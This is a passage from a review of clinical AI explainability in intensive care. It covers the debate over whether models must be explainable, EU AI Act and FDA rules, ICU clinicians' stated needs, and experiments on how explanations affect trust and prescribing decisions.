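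Duan's results are more encouraging. The test changes a few sparse features, or a few numbers in the original code, to shift the predicted value of one ECG measurement by a set amount, and records how much the predictions for unrelated kinds of measurement move. Sparse features caused less of this spillover in all five models that qualified for the test. The typical unwanted change was 69% to 114% of the intended one with sparse features, compared with 132% to 213% with the original numbers, so shifting one prediction still moved unrelated ones by a similar amount. Only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements could be shifted reliably enough to include, and the predictions came from simple probes on the code rather than from a diagnostic model.

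## Arguments and legal rules on whether clinical AI must be explainable

Researchers can only partly interpret latent codes, and attributions for the same prediction often disagree. A strict rule that clinical AI must be explainable could therefore keep many models out of hospitals. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether such a rule is justified and found no consensus and no trend over time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the two sides the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View". On the Validation View, the more accurate and reliable a tool has proved to be, the less it needs to be explained.

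### Why tested accuracy might be enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended the validation view in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as its leading proponent. He argues that doctors often know little about why treatments work. For example, they have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood because experience and trials showed that it helped, even though its mechanism was not settled. London concludes that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine" and that careful testing is often more reliable than theory. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will misdiagnose some patients who would otherwise have been treated correctly.

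One reply is that a drug's effect carries over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Intensive care has similar cases, such as the Boston model of Jang and colleagues, which did poorly when applied unchanged elsewhere. But these failures are a reason to test a model in every hospital that uses it. Explaining one patient's score wouldn't reveal that the model ranks patients poorly overall.

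Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that explanations can't replace testing, but they see no need to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, and many enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial. Cinà and colleagues also point out that medicine doesn't treat all opaque tools like drugs. Only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how they fail. This is a good argument for hospitals to employ people who understand their models, though it doesn't show that every doctor needs an explanation with every score.

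### Errors that an explanation might reveal

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a commentary on intensive care, describes a model trained on MIMIC-III to predict deaths in hospital. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. If a hospital changed how it arranged such visits, the predictions could become inaccurate even if the patients stayed the same.

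A well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. London replies that the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. He seems right, but somebody had to notice the pattern first, and testing the model on past patients wouldn't have exposed it, because the pattern made the predictions more accurate.

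Both examples concern how a model behaves across many patients. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanations can help users understand such behaviour, but they called current explanations of single predictions a "false hope" and preferred thorough validation. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and falls back on intuition.

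Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images. If a method highlights the area around a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney, because individual pixels have no meaning. A glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction.

This answer is only partly convincing for intensive care, because a high score for lactate may reflect the decision to order the test rather than the value. The doctor could still catch some errors, such as a lactate result from a mislabelled sample. Experiments can test whether doctors do catch more errors when they see explanations.

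### Responsibility and liability

Suppose a doctor relies on a low risk score to move a patient out of intensive care, and the patient deteriorates. Some legal scholars argue that if the family sues, the doctor can't defend the decision by saying the score seemed reasonable, because the doctor doesn't know the reasons behind it. The family can answer that the harm itself shows the score was unreasonable.

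Blackman and Veerapen reply that what matters is whether the doctor's own decision process was reasonable, and that good decisions can have bad outcomes. They compare a model's output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors still weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. Blackman and Veerapen reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

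If a model causes harm, a court may have to decide whether it was defective. Some scholars predict that courts will need technical explanations to do this. Others predict that court experts will instead ask for the model's parameters, training data and test results, and run their own audit. The second view is more plausible for a latent code, since an attribution for one patient would be poor evidence that the whole model is defective.

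Without reasons for a score, a doctor who disagrees with it can't tell whether the model has picked up something important or missed it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that people often know things that aren't in the database and can't work out how much this information should change a black box's score.

The doctor of the invented 48-hour patient has this problem, because the model's inputs don't include the noradrenaline that raised her blood pressure. The doctor could see from a list of inputs that the drug is missing and that the model may underestimate the patient's risk, but not by how much. A points-based score would at least show how many points the patient lost when her pressure recovered, so the doctor could judge what her risk would be without that change.

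### Consent and the end of treatment

Some ethicists argue that patients can't give informed consent to care based on a model's output unless someone can explain that output. Critics usually reply that consent requires information about risks and benefits rather than mechanisms. Patients already accept treatment for illnesses with no known cause, and Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

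Blackman and Veerapen add a dilemma. A doctor who has other information about the patient can use it to explain the decision, even if the model is a black box. A doctor who has no other information couldn't check the model's explanation anyway. The second claim doesn't always hold, because a doctor with no independent opinion on a patient's risk could still see that an explanation depends on a faulty measurement.

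Consent in intensive care often concerns whether to continue treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that disputes over treatment that doctors consider futile often arise from a lack of openness about the patient's prospects and about whether the real reason for stopping is futility or scarce resources. A black-box model may be poorly suited to these conversations. The article also considers whether a more accurate prognosis could make up for this. It might if the doctor can explain the decision in other ways, but a family that already distrusts the hospital is unlikely to accept a percentage as a reason.

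### Fairness

An opaque model could treat some groups of patients worse without anyone noticing. Supporters of explainability say that explanations would expose this. Blackman and Veerapen reply that biased training data affect explainable models just as much and that any model can be tested for bias.

Attributions are a weak tool for detecting bias because they only score the model's inputs. If a model doesn't receive a patient's race, race can't appear in its attributions, even if the latent code contains it. Comparing predictions with outcomes in each group would show whether the model performs worse for some patients, regardless of what the latent code contains.

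Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, made such a comparison on eICU records. SAPS II, an older severity score, ranked patients fairly well in every ethnic group, with AUROCs of 0.828 to 0.893. Although its points are public and anyone can follow how it calculates a risk, it greatly overestimated mortality. In every group, only about half as many patients died as it predicted.

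The argument from fair procedure is harder to answer with test results. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of what London says about medical uncertainty but argues that decisions about scarce resources need reasons that people can examine. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the one who doesn't get it has a claim to know why, even if the model is accurate on average. Opponents answer that a human makes the final decision and can give the reasons. Blackman and Veerapen therefore rule out only black boxes that decide alone. This answer works if the human weighs the case, but if staff nearly always follow the model's score, the score is the only reason they can give, which leaves the patient nothing to challenge.

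### Scientific understanding

Explanations might also reveal unknown medical relationships, but some worry that doctors will mistake a correlation for a cause. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible in cancer patients because theory suggested that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Blackman and Veerapen consider the whole argument irrelevant because clinical AI exists to help with care. That seems right for a bedside tool. Researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses and test them separately, without hospitals having to show explanations to doctors.

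### Interpretable models instead of explained ones

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can follow, rather than use opaque models and try to explain them. An explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, she argues, because it would then equal the original model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases belong to the other 10%.

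She also warns that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without reflecting how the model makes them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have depended only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

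Complicated models are also more prone to errors in their input data. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of the forms will contain at least one, compared with 14% for forms with 15 entries. Software fills in most ICU data automatically, which avoids typing errors but not other faults, such as a loose sensor.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, respond that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's computation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. Hatherley and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps users to predict the model's behaviour and to justify their own decisions. For justification, they would combine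 the explanation with information about how the developers built and tested the system.

Rudin's argument is strongest against methods that replace the model with a simpler one, such as LIME, and weaker against narrow statements about the model. A statement such as "With a normal lactate, this model's risk would be 27% instead of 31%" can be exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. The comparison with colleagues is also limited, because a doctor can question a colleague further and learn over time when to trust them.

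Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Does accuracy suffer in intensive care?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful variables. Blackman and Veerapen disagree on mathematical grounds, arguing that explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can at most match the accuracy of the best model overall.

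This is true of the best possible models, but nobody knows which those are. Developers choose a model using limited data from past patients, and a restriction can keep them from choosing one that fits those patients too closely. When Zhu and colleagues, whose group includes Rudin, required the risk to move in only one direction as certain measurements got worse, their scores became more accurate on patients from other hospitals.

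Their method, GroupFasterRisk, searches for a points-based score that uses few variables. In one version with 15 variables, a patient aged 67 gets 7 points for age, and a patient on a ventilator gets 9. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk of dying in hospital, and 60 points means 29.8%. Zhu and colleagues built the scores on MIMIC-III and tested them on eICU:

| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU |
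|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are existing severity scores. Among the machine learning models that Zhu and colleagues compared, random forests, which combine many decision trees, had the highest AUROC. They had about a million parameters, while the new scores had at most 82, so readability reduced performance only slightly here. The comparison didn't include a deep network, and each score makes a single prediction from the first 24 hours.

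Comparisons of deep networks with other models have given mixed results. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) found that deep models consistently did best, especially with raw time series as input. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) describes a 2020 meta-analysis by Bellamy and colleagues in which recurrent networks only slightly outperformed logistic regression. In *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024), boosted trees beat two deep networks at predicting death and length of stay.

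The newest studies of single predictions are small or cover narrow groups of patients:

- *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.823 for logistic regression and 0.855 for boosted trees. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on the measure that gives more weight to the rare deaths.
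- Liu, Fan and Zou, in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, compared six models for critically ill stroke patients, and logistic regression with nine variables had the highest AUROC.
- *Assessing in-hospital mortality risk in ICU lung cancer patients using machine learning* found that boosted trees did best, ahead of logistic regression and a neural network. One of the main predictors was the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over, so the result says little about bedside use.

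Rudin's claim holds up well for one prediction per stay. But an interpretable model needs good variables. Ragkousis and Parbhoo restricted a decision tree to organ failure levels, and it did much worse than an unrestricted network.

The evidence is weaker for models that make predictions throughout a stay. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) lists boosted trees as the best model for most combinations of task and dataset, and a recurrent network for some of the others. But the trees used hand-crafted summaries of the record, and a person can't follow the sum of hundreds of trees. These results show that a deep network was often unnecessary, but not that an interpretable model would have been good enough. Comparisons between points-based scores and newer foundation models such as ICareFM are hard to find.

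Rudin's milder rule would help fill this gap with little effort. Training a GroupFasterRisk score on 30,238 patients took at most two hours on a laptop. If a hospital knew that a readable score's AUROC was 0.01 lower than a deep model's, it could decide whether that difference justified using the opaque model.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to inform people about certain automated decisions. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen note the objection that the clearest wording for such a right is in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The main restriction applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it has limited force when a doctor makes the decision. Rudin adds that it is unclear whether the regulation requires an explanation to be accurate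 or complete.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more specific rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".
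- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A patient whose doctor used an ordinary ICU risk model would usually have no claim under the article.

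Under the 2024 text, Article 86 and the duties on Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products. The deadlines for hospitals and developers may therefore have changed, and the latest consolidated version of the Act gives the current ones.

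These articles do not require anyone to explain what the numbers in a latent code mean. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* likewise reads the Act as requiring documentation and information for users, without prescribing explanation methods. Developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators that describes the system's general logic and main design choices. For the 48-hour model, this would include the fact that an encoder compresses the record into 94 numbers, but not what each number represents.

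### US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the doctor doesn't rely mainly on them. It also must not analyse medical images or patterns and signals from patient-monitoring devices.

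To allow such a review, the FDA's 2022 guidance recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, the algorithm's logic in plain language, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It also recommends that the software show relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing values. The guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some tools, including certain ones that give a single recommendation.

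Many ICU models would fail the test for reasons unrelated to their codes. The 48-hour model uses repeated heart rates from a bedside monitor, which the 2022 guidance would probably count as a pattern. An alarm for shock would also be time-critical. If a model fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device, but the developer can still seek authorisation with evidence of safety and performance, even if nobody can interpret the code.

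A separate federal rule covers certified health-record software. From January 2025, it required software that supplies a predictive model to give users access to 31 items of information about the model, including its intended use, training data, known risks, and tests of fairness and performance on outside data. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements. The items describe the model as a whole, so a developer could supply all 31 without explaining an individual patient's score or what any number in the latent code represents.

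## What intensive care clinicians say they want from explanations

The law largely leaves developers and hospitals to decide what an explanation should contain, so researchers have asked the doctors and nurses who would use one. What these clinicians ask for in an interview may differ from what they look at or act on during a shift.

### Surveys of trust in AI

The commentary *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals either disagreed that AI can be used reliably in ICU decisions or were unsure. The survey comes from *Moving towards clinical use of artificial intelligence in intensive care medicine* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2022), a three-page article published a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The commentary suggests that distrust of black boxes may partly explain the figure, but the question was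 about reliability, and someone who doubts that a model is reliable might want a clinical trial more than an explanation.

Newer surveys have asked about explanations more directly. Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, analysed 510 responses from 2023, about half from people certified in intensive care. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2026), in *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, reported a 2024 survey of 445 physicians with intensive care experience. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* covers acute care more broadly.

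| Statement | Agreed | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| I would use AI decision support | 94.7% | Theilen and colleagues |
| I would refuse it if its rule were not transparently reproducible | 68.4% | Theilen and colleagues |
| Over time, people might accept its recommendations without reflection | 81.4% | Theilen and colleagues |
| AI should be comprehensible to the treating physician | 87.1% | Giebel and colleagues |
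| Understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust | 79% | *Clinician Trust and Human Factors* |
| AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights | 47% | *Clinician Trust and Human Factors* |

The last row is the closest to the 2022 question. In that row, 53% were unsure or disagreed, but the two surveys had different respondents and wording, so the drop from 71% may not be real.

At least 63% of respondents must have agreed with both statements in the first two rows, so most would use AI but would refuse a system that wasn't transparent. A strict reading of "transparently reproducible" would rule out any model with a latent code, though few respondents probably had that in mind. The percentages also include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Respondents who already had experience with AI were less likely to reject algorithms they couldn't follow. Using AI may have reassured them,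 or they may have been more relaxed about it from the start.

Few of the people invited to these surveys replied. Of the 38,965 people who received the email from Theilen and colleagues, 454 clicked on the link, and a reminder brought 328 more clicks. In Germany, 8.3% of the physicians contacted returned the questionnaire. Of those included in the analysis, 82% were men and 92% were senior or chief physicians. With 445 responses, sampling error on the 87.1% would be only about 3 percentage points either way, but the views of those who didn't reply could change the figure much more.

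### Asking in more detail

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency clinicians for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), an early study of the subject. The clinicians wanted to know which variables were behind a prediction, how certain the model was and how the patient's course over time had affected the prediction. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their own decisions.

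Three recent studies asked ICU staff similar questions:

- Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held two group interviews of about 35 minutes with three resident doctors and four nurses in Bristol. The participants discussed two example patients but didn't try out a model. A journal accepted the study in October 2026 under a new title, *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems*, which no longer mentions explainable AI.
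- Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs. They showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead.
- Jung, in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed mock-up screens to four resident physicians and four nurses in Dresden. The system would recommend ventilator settings. The screens contained synthetic data, and the design didn't depend on any particular algorithm.

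Groups this small can reveal a need that developers overlooked, but they can't show how common it is. If one in five ICU clinicians held a view, there would be about a 21% chance that a random group of seven included nobody who held it. These groups also weren't random. The Australian team started with its own clinical collaborators and asked them to suggest others, and the Dresden physicians belonged to a research group that was helping develop the system.

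*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 interview and focus-group studies from 2020 to 2024. Its search ended in June 2024, so it doesn't include the three studies above and can serve as a partial check on them. Only two of the 16 studies took place entirely in intensive care, one in a children's unit and one in a neurosurgical unit.

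### Changes over time

Clinicians agree most clearly on wanting to see trends. When deciding whether a patient is ready to leave, a Bristol doctor said, "it's all about the trend". A nurse there pointed out that a blood pressure that is normal for most people can be abnormal for some patients, so a single value may mislead. In Australia, ten of the 14 participants wanted information they could act on, such as physiological trends, rather than isolated routine figures. A participant in the children's unit study in the review similarly wanted to be able to say simply that "pulse ox is decreasing, creatinine is increasing".

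These are requests to see how the patient has changed, but the Dresden participants didn't want a history of attribution scores for daily work. Jung showed them a heat map of how important each parameter had been for earlier recommendations. The physicians thought it might be useful for research, and the nurses thought their colleagues wouldn't be interested. Both groups preferred a bar chart of the seven most important parameters for the current recommendation.

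A larger online comparison seems to have found the opposite. In it, 206 clinicians recruited through the survey platform Prolific assessed three displays of SHAP scores for a model that uses ten variables over seven hours to predict whether a patient will need intubation. They rated a heat map above both a bar chart and a force plot, which shows the scores pushing the prediction up or down.

The two results may be compatible. The intubation heat map combined the scores with trends in the patient's measurements, whereas the Dresden heat map showed only the importance of each parameter over time. All three intubation displays included time, so the comparison didn't test whether clinicians would have preferred a simple snapshot.

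Showing trends and other context next to a score can mislead clinicians about what the score is based on. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a tool calculated a severity score from a chest X-ray and displayed the patient's vital signs and laboratory values beside it. Physicians wrongly assumed that these values were part of the score. Similarly, if the screen showed the invented 48-hour patient's noradrenaline next to her predicted risk, a doctor might think the model had taken the drug into account, although it isn't among the inputs. The display should mark which values the model used.

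### Something to act on

In eight of the 16 reviewed studies, participants wanted information that would help them decide what to do next. Some wanted the explanation to focus on variables that treatment could change. One participant dismissed a history of high blood pressure because "You're not going to be able to do anything about that". A physician in Dresden wrote "Which consequences should be drawn?" beside the bar chart of important parameters.

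Clinicians don't necessarily want the system to choose the treatment. A Bristol doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action", and a nurse in the same study thought that staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". One doctor worried that even a list of options might stop them from thinking of one that wasn't on it. Some Australian participants would have liked the system to suggest tests. A senior doctor there would trust it to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

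Clinicians seem to want help deciding where to look. An attribution can provide some of that help, for example by prompting a doctor to check whether a surprising lactate result is correct, but it can't show which treatment would work. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the systems they reviewed weren't designed to help clinicians choose what to change, although clinicians often used the explanations that way.

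### Reading time and model detail

Nearly everyone wanted explanations to be short. Half of the Australian participants asked for simple, concise explanations that they could open if they chose. The Bristol participants wanted a basic summary, with more detail a click away, inside software they already used. A participant in the children's unit study imagined having to do "mental gymnastics" at three in the morning.

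The Dresden screens had two levels of this kind. Physicians and nurses both liked the first, which showed how certain the system was and warned of unusual input values. For the second, physicians chose the most detailed list of inputs, with values and times, while nurses chose the shortest, which showed only whether each input was available. Nurses also said they would rarely need the second level.

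SHAP plots are often hard to read quickly. Participants had trouble with the plots or values in four of the reviewed studies, and one participant in the neurosurgical unit objected, "I am not a mathematician". The bar chart in Dresden was easier to understand, but most nurses still didn't consider it suitable for their work.

Clinicians differ in how much they want to know about the model itself. In two of the reviewed studies, participants cared about the output and not about how the model worked. In two others, some wanted to understand the model as a whole, and in one of these, those who knew more about predictive modelling wanted more information. This may help to interpret the German survey, in which 87.1% wanted "comprehensible" AI. Many of them could probably be satisfied with understandable reasons for a score and good evidence that the model works. Nine of the 14 Australian participants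 linked their trust to evidence or clinical usefulness, and six wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased.

### Junior and senior staff

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most to junior clinicians and when a tool is new, and become less important as users gain experience with it. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only two of the 14 participants said that the need for explanations depends on a clinician's experience, and the quotation illustrating this is a senior nurse's opinion of junior staff. Three participants had less than ten years' experience. Each participant gave a single interview about a prototype, so the researchers couldn't observe how anyone's needs changed with use.

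The other studies don't show whether junior or senior doctors need explanations more. The Bristol groups included no consultants, and the German survey included few junior doctors. Theilen and colleagues found that willingness to use AI decreased with age and experience, but the correlations were weak (−0.16 and −0.11), and someone can be unenthusiastic about AI and still want explanations.

If juniors do rely on explanations more, they may also be worse at noticing bad ones. The Dresden physicians worried that inexperienced users would learn incorrect medical rules from a simplified explanation. Participants in several reviewed studies feared that staff would follow a system without thinking, and some were referring to novices.

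It is also hard to tell why the nurses in Dresden preferred less detail than the physicians. The nurses had at least nine years of intensive care experience, while the physicians were residents who already knew the project. The nurses also got a longer introduction and slightly different screens. Their preference could reflect their role, their experience or how new the system was to them.

### When explanations disagree

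The Australian study is unusual because it showed clinicians conflicting explanations. For one patient, one method's main factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other method's three factors didn't include it. For a second patient, both methods included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The participants were mostly untroubled by differences between explanations. They treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, and different explanations could lead to the same examination. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

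This attitude makes sense for an alarm whose only purpose is to bring someone to the bedside. It would be riskier if the explanation affected what that person did next. Three participants said ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one doctor said information out of context could "make me less certain".

The result also depends on the cases shown. The prediction was correct in both, but a clinician on duty doesn't yet know whether an alert is right. Conflicting explanations might be more worrying when the patient looks well. Rahman and colleagues describe both methods as having predicted the deterioration, so the explanations may have come from two different models, as they did in the earlier study by Brankovic and colleagues on which the tool was based. If so, each explanation could have been faithful to its own model.

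### Why a preferred explanation may be unfaithful

None of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful, and the Dresden study couldn't have, because its screens had no underlying model. Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is clear and medically sensible, but they can't tell from a screen what the model computed.

Following clinicians' preferences could make explanations less faithful to the model. The senior nurse in Australia saw little value in an explanation that listed length of stay, because staff already know that longer stays bring more complications. She wanted physiological variables instead. But Brankovic and colleagues had found that administrative variables such as length of stay often ranked first in the SHAP explanations for their boosted trees. If such a model relies on length of stay, leaving that variable out of the explanation would make it more useful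 to the nurse but less accurate about the model.

Grouping explanations by organ system raises a similar problem. A Bristol doctor suggested a flag showing that a patient is "being held up by brain and cardiovascular", which matches how ICU doctors often summarise a case. A doctor who finds this display natural might conclude that the model itself works organ by organ, even if the grouping was added afterwards, as it largely was in Yeo and colleagues' sparse autoencoder.

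The Dresden physicians recognised this danger in one case. Jung showed them an "if-then" rule that approximated how the system reached its recommendation. Three of the four found it easy to understand and visually appealing, but all four considered it unsuitable for clinical practice, and two wrote that it would give "false security". They had helped to develop the system and knew that the rule was only an approximation, but a doctor who saw it during a night shift might not know that.

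Developers can avoid some of this by testing the attribution method on the model before asking clinicians to choose between displays of the same scores. Clinicians who prefer the heat map to the bar chart are then judging readability. If testing shows that length of stay affects the model's output, developers can move it to the second screen but shouldn't remove it.

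## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

Measuring how an explanation affects clinicians' decisions takes an experiment, whereas interviews can establish what clinicians want from it. Researchers have measured how much clinicians say they trust a model, how often they agree with it, and how often they decide correctly. One of these measures can rise while another falls, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

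### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Suppose doctors use a model that predicts whether each of 100 patients will need a ventilator within 12 hours. The model is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20. One group of doctors sees only the predictions, and a similar group also sees explanations:

| Outcome | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.2 |
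| Correct predictions followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 72% |

With explanations, the doctors trust the model more and agree with it more often, but they make six fewer correct decisions overall, with four more when the model is right and ten fewer when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust.

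Whether explanations help or harm overall depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, explanations might raise the share of correct predictions that doctors follow from 80% to 85%, and the share of wrong ones from 30% to 80%. If the model were wrong about only 5 patients in 100, the doctors would gain about five correct decisions and lose two or three. The gains and losses would be equal if one prediction in 11 were wrong. An experiment that deliberately includes many errors could therefore find that explanations do harm, even if they would help in a hospital with a more reliable model.

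An experiment also has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, so some clinicians have to get the same advice without an explanation. If the experiment only compares clinicians who get advice and an explanation with clinicians who work alone, any improvement could come from the advice.

### Reported trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) found only ten studies published up to March 2023 that had tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had no effect in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. The risk of bias was moderate or higher in all ten.

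A count like this gives very different studies equal weight. One of the five positive studies asked 295 physicians whether they intended to use AI, and another surveyed ten doctors. One of the studies that found no effect measured trust using 13 physicians' confidence ratings, although a doctor can be confident in a diagnosis without trusting the model that suggested it.

Greater trust can also come with worse decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an online experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 healthcare professionals. When the system displayed high confidence, participants trusted it much more, but they relied on it too heavily and their diagnoses became less accurate. The invented table shows the same pattern, although a confidence score gives only the system's certainty and not its reasons.

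*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. This discrepancy makes it important that later experiments record what clinicians do as well as how they rate the system.

### Prescribing for sepsis

Two experiments used the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups, called states, and for each state recommends the doses it estimates will give patients the best chance of survival.

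In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 ICU doctors prescribed for patients from MIMIC-III. Each doctor treated some patients using the record alone. For other patients, the doctor also saw either what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the model's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation listing the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's state. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, which isolates the effect of the explanation.

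The table shows how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose using the record alone:

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Model's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Model's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The model's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further detectable effect. The figures count changes in either direction, so some of each shift would appear by chance even if the information had no influence. The 70 ml shift when doctors saw other doctors' doses was not statistically significant.

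The explanation was also weak. The software ranked measurements by how close they were to the average for the patient's state. This ranking shows how the patient resembles others in that state, but not why the state calls for a particular dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 seconds with the advice alone, so many may barely have read the explanation.

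Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure the model's influence on prescriptions but not whether it improved them.

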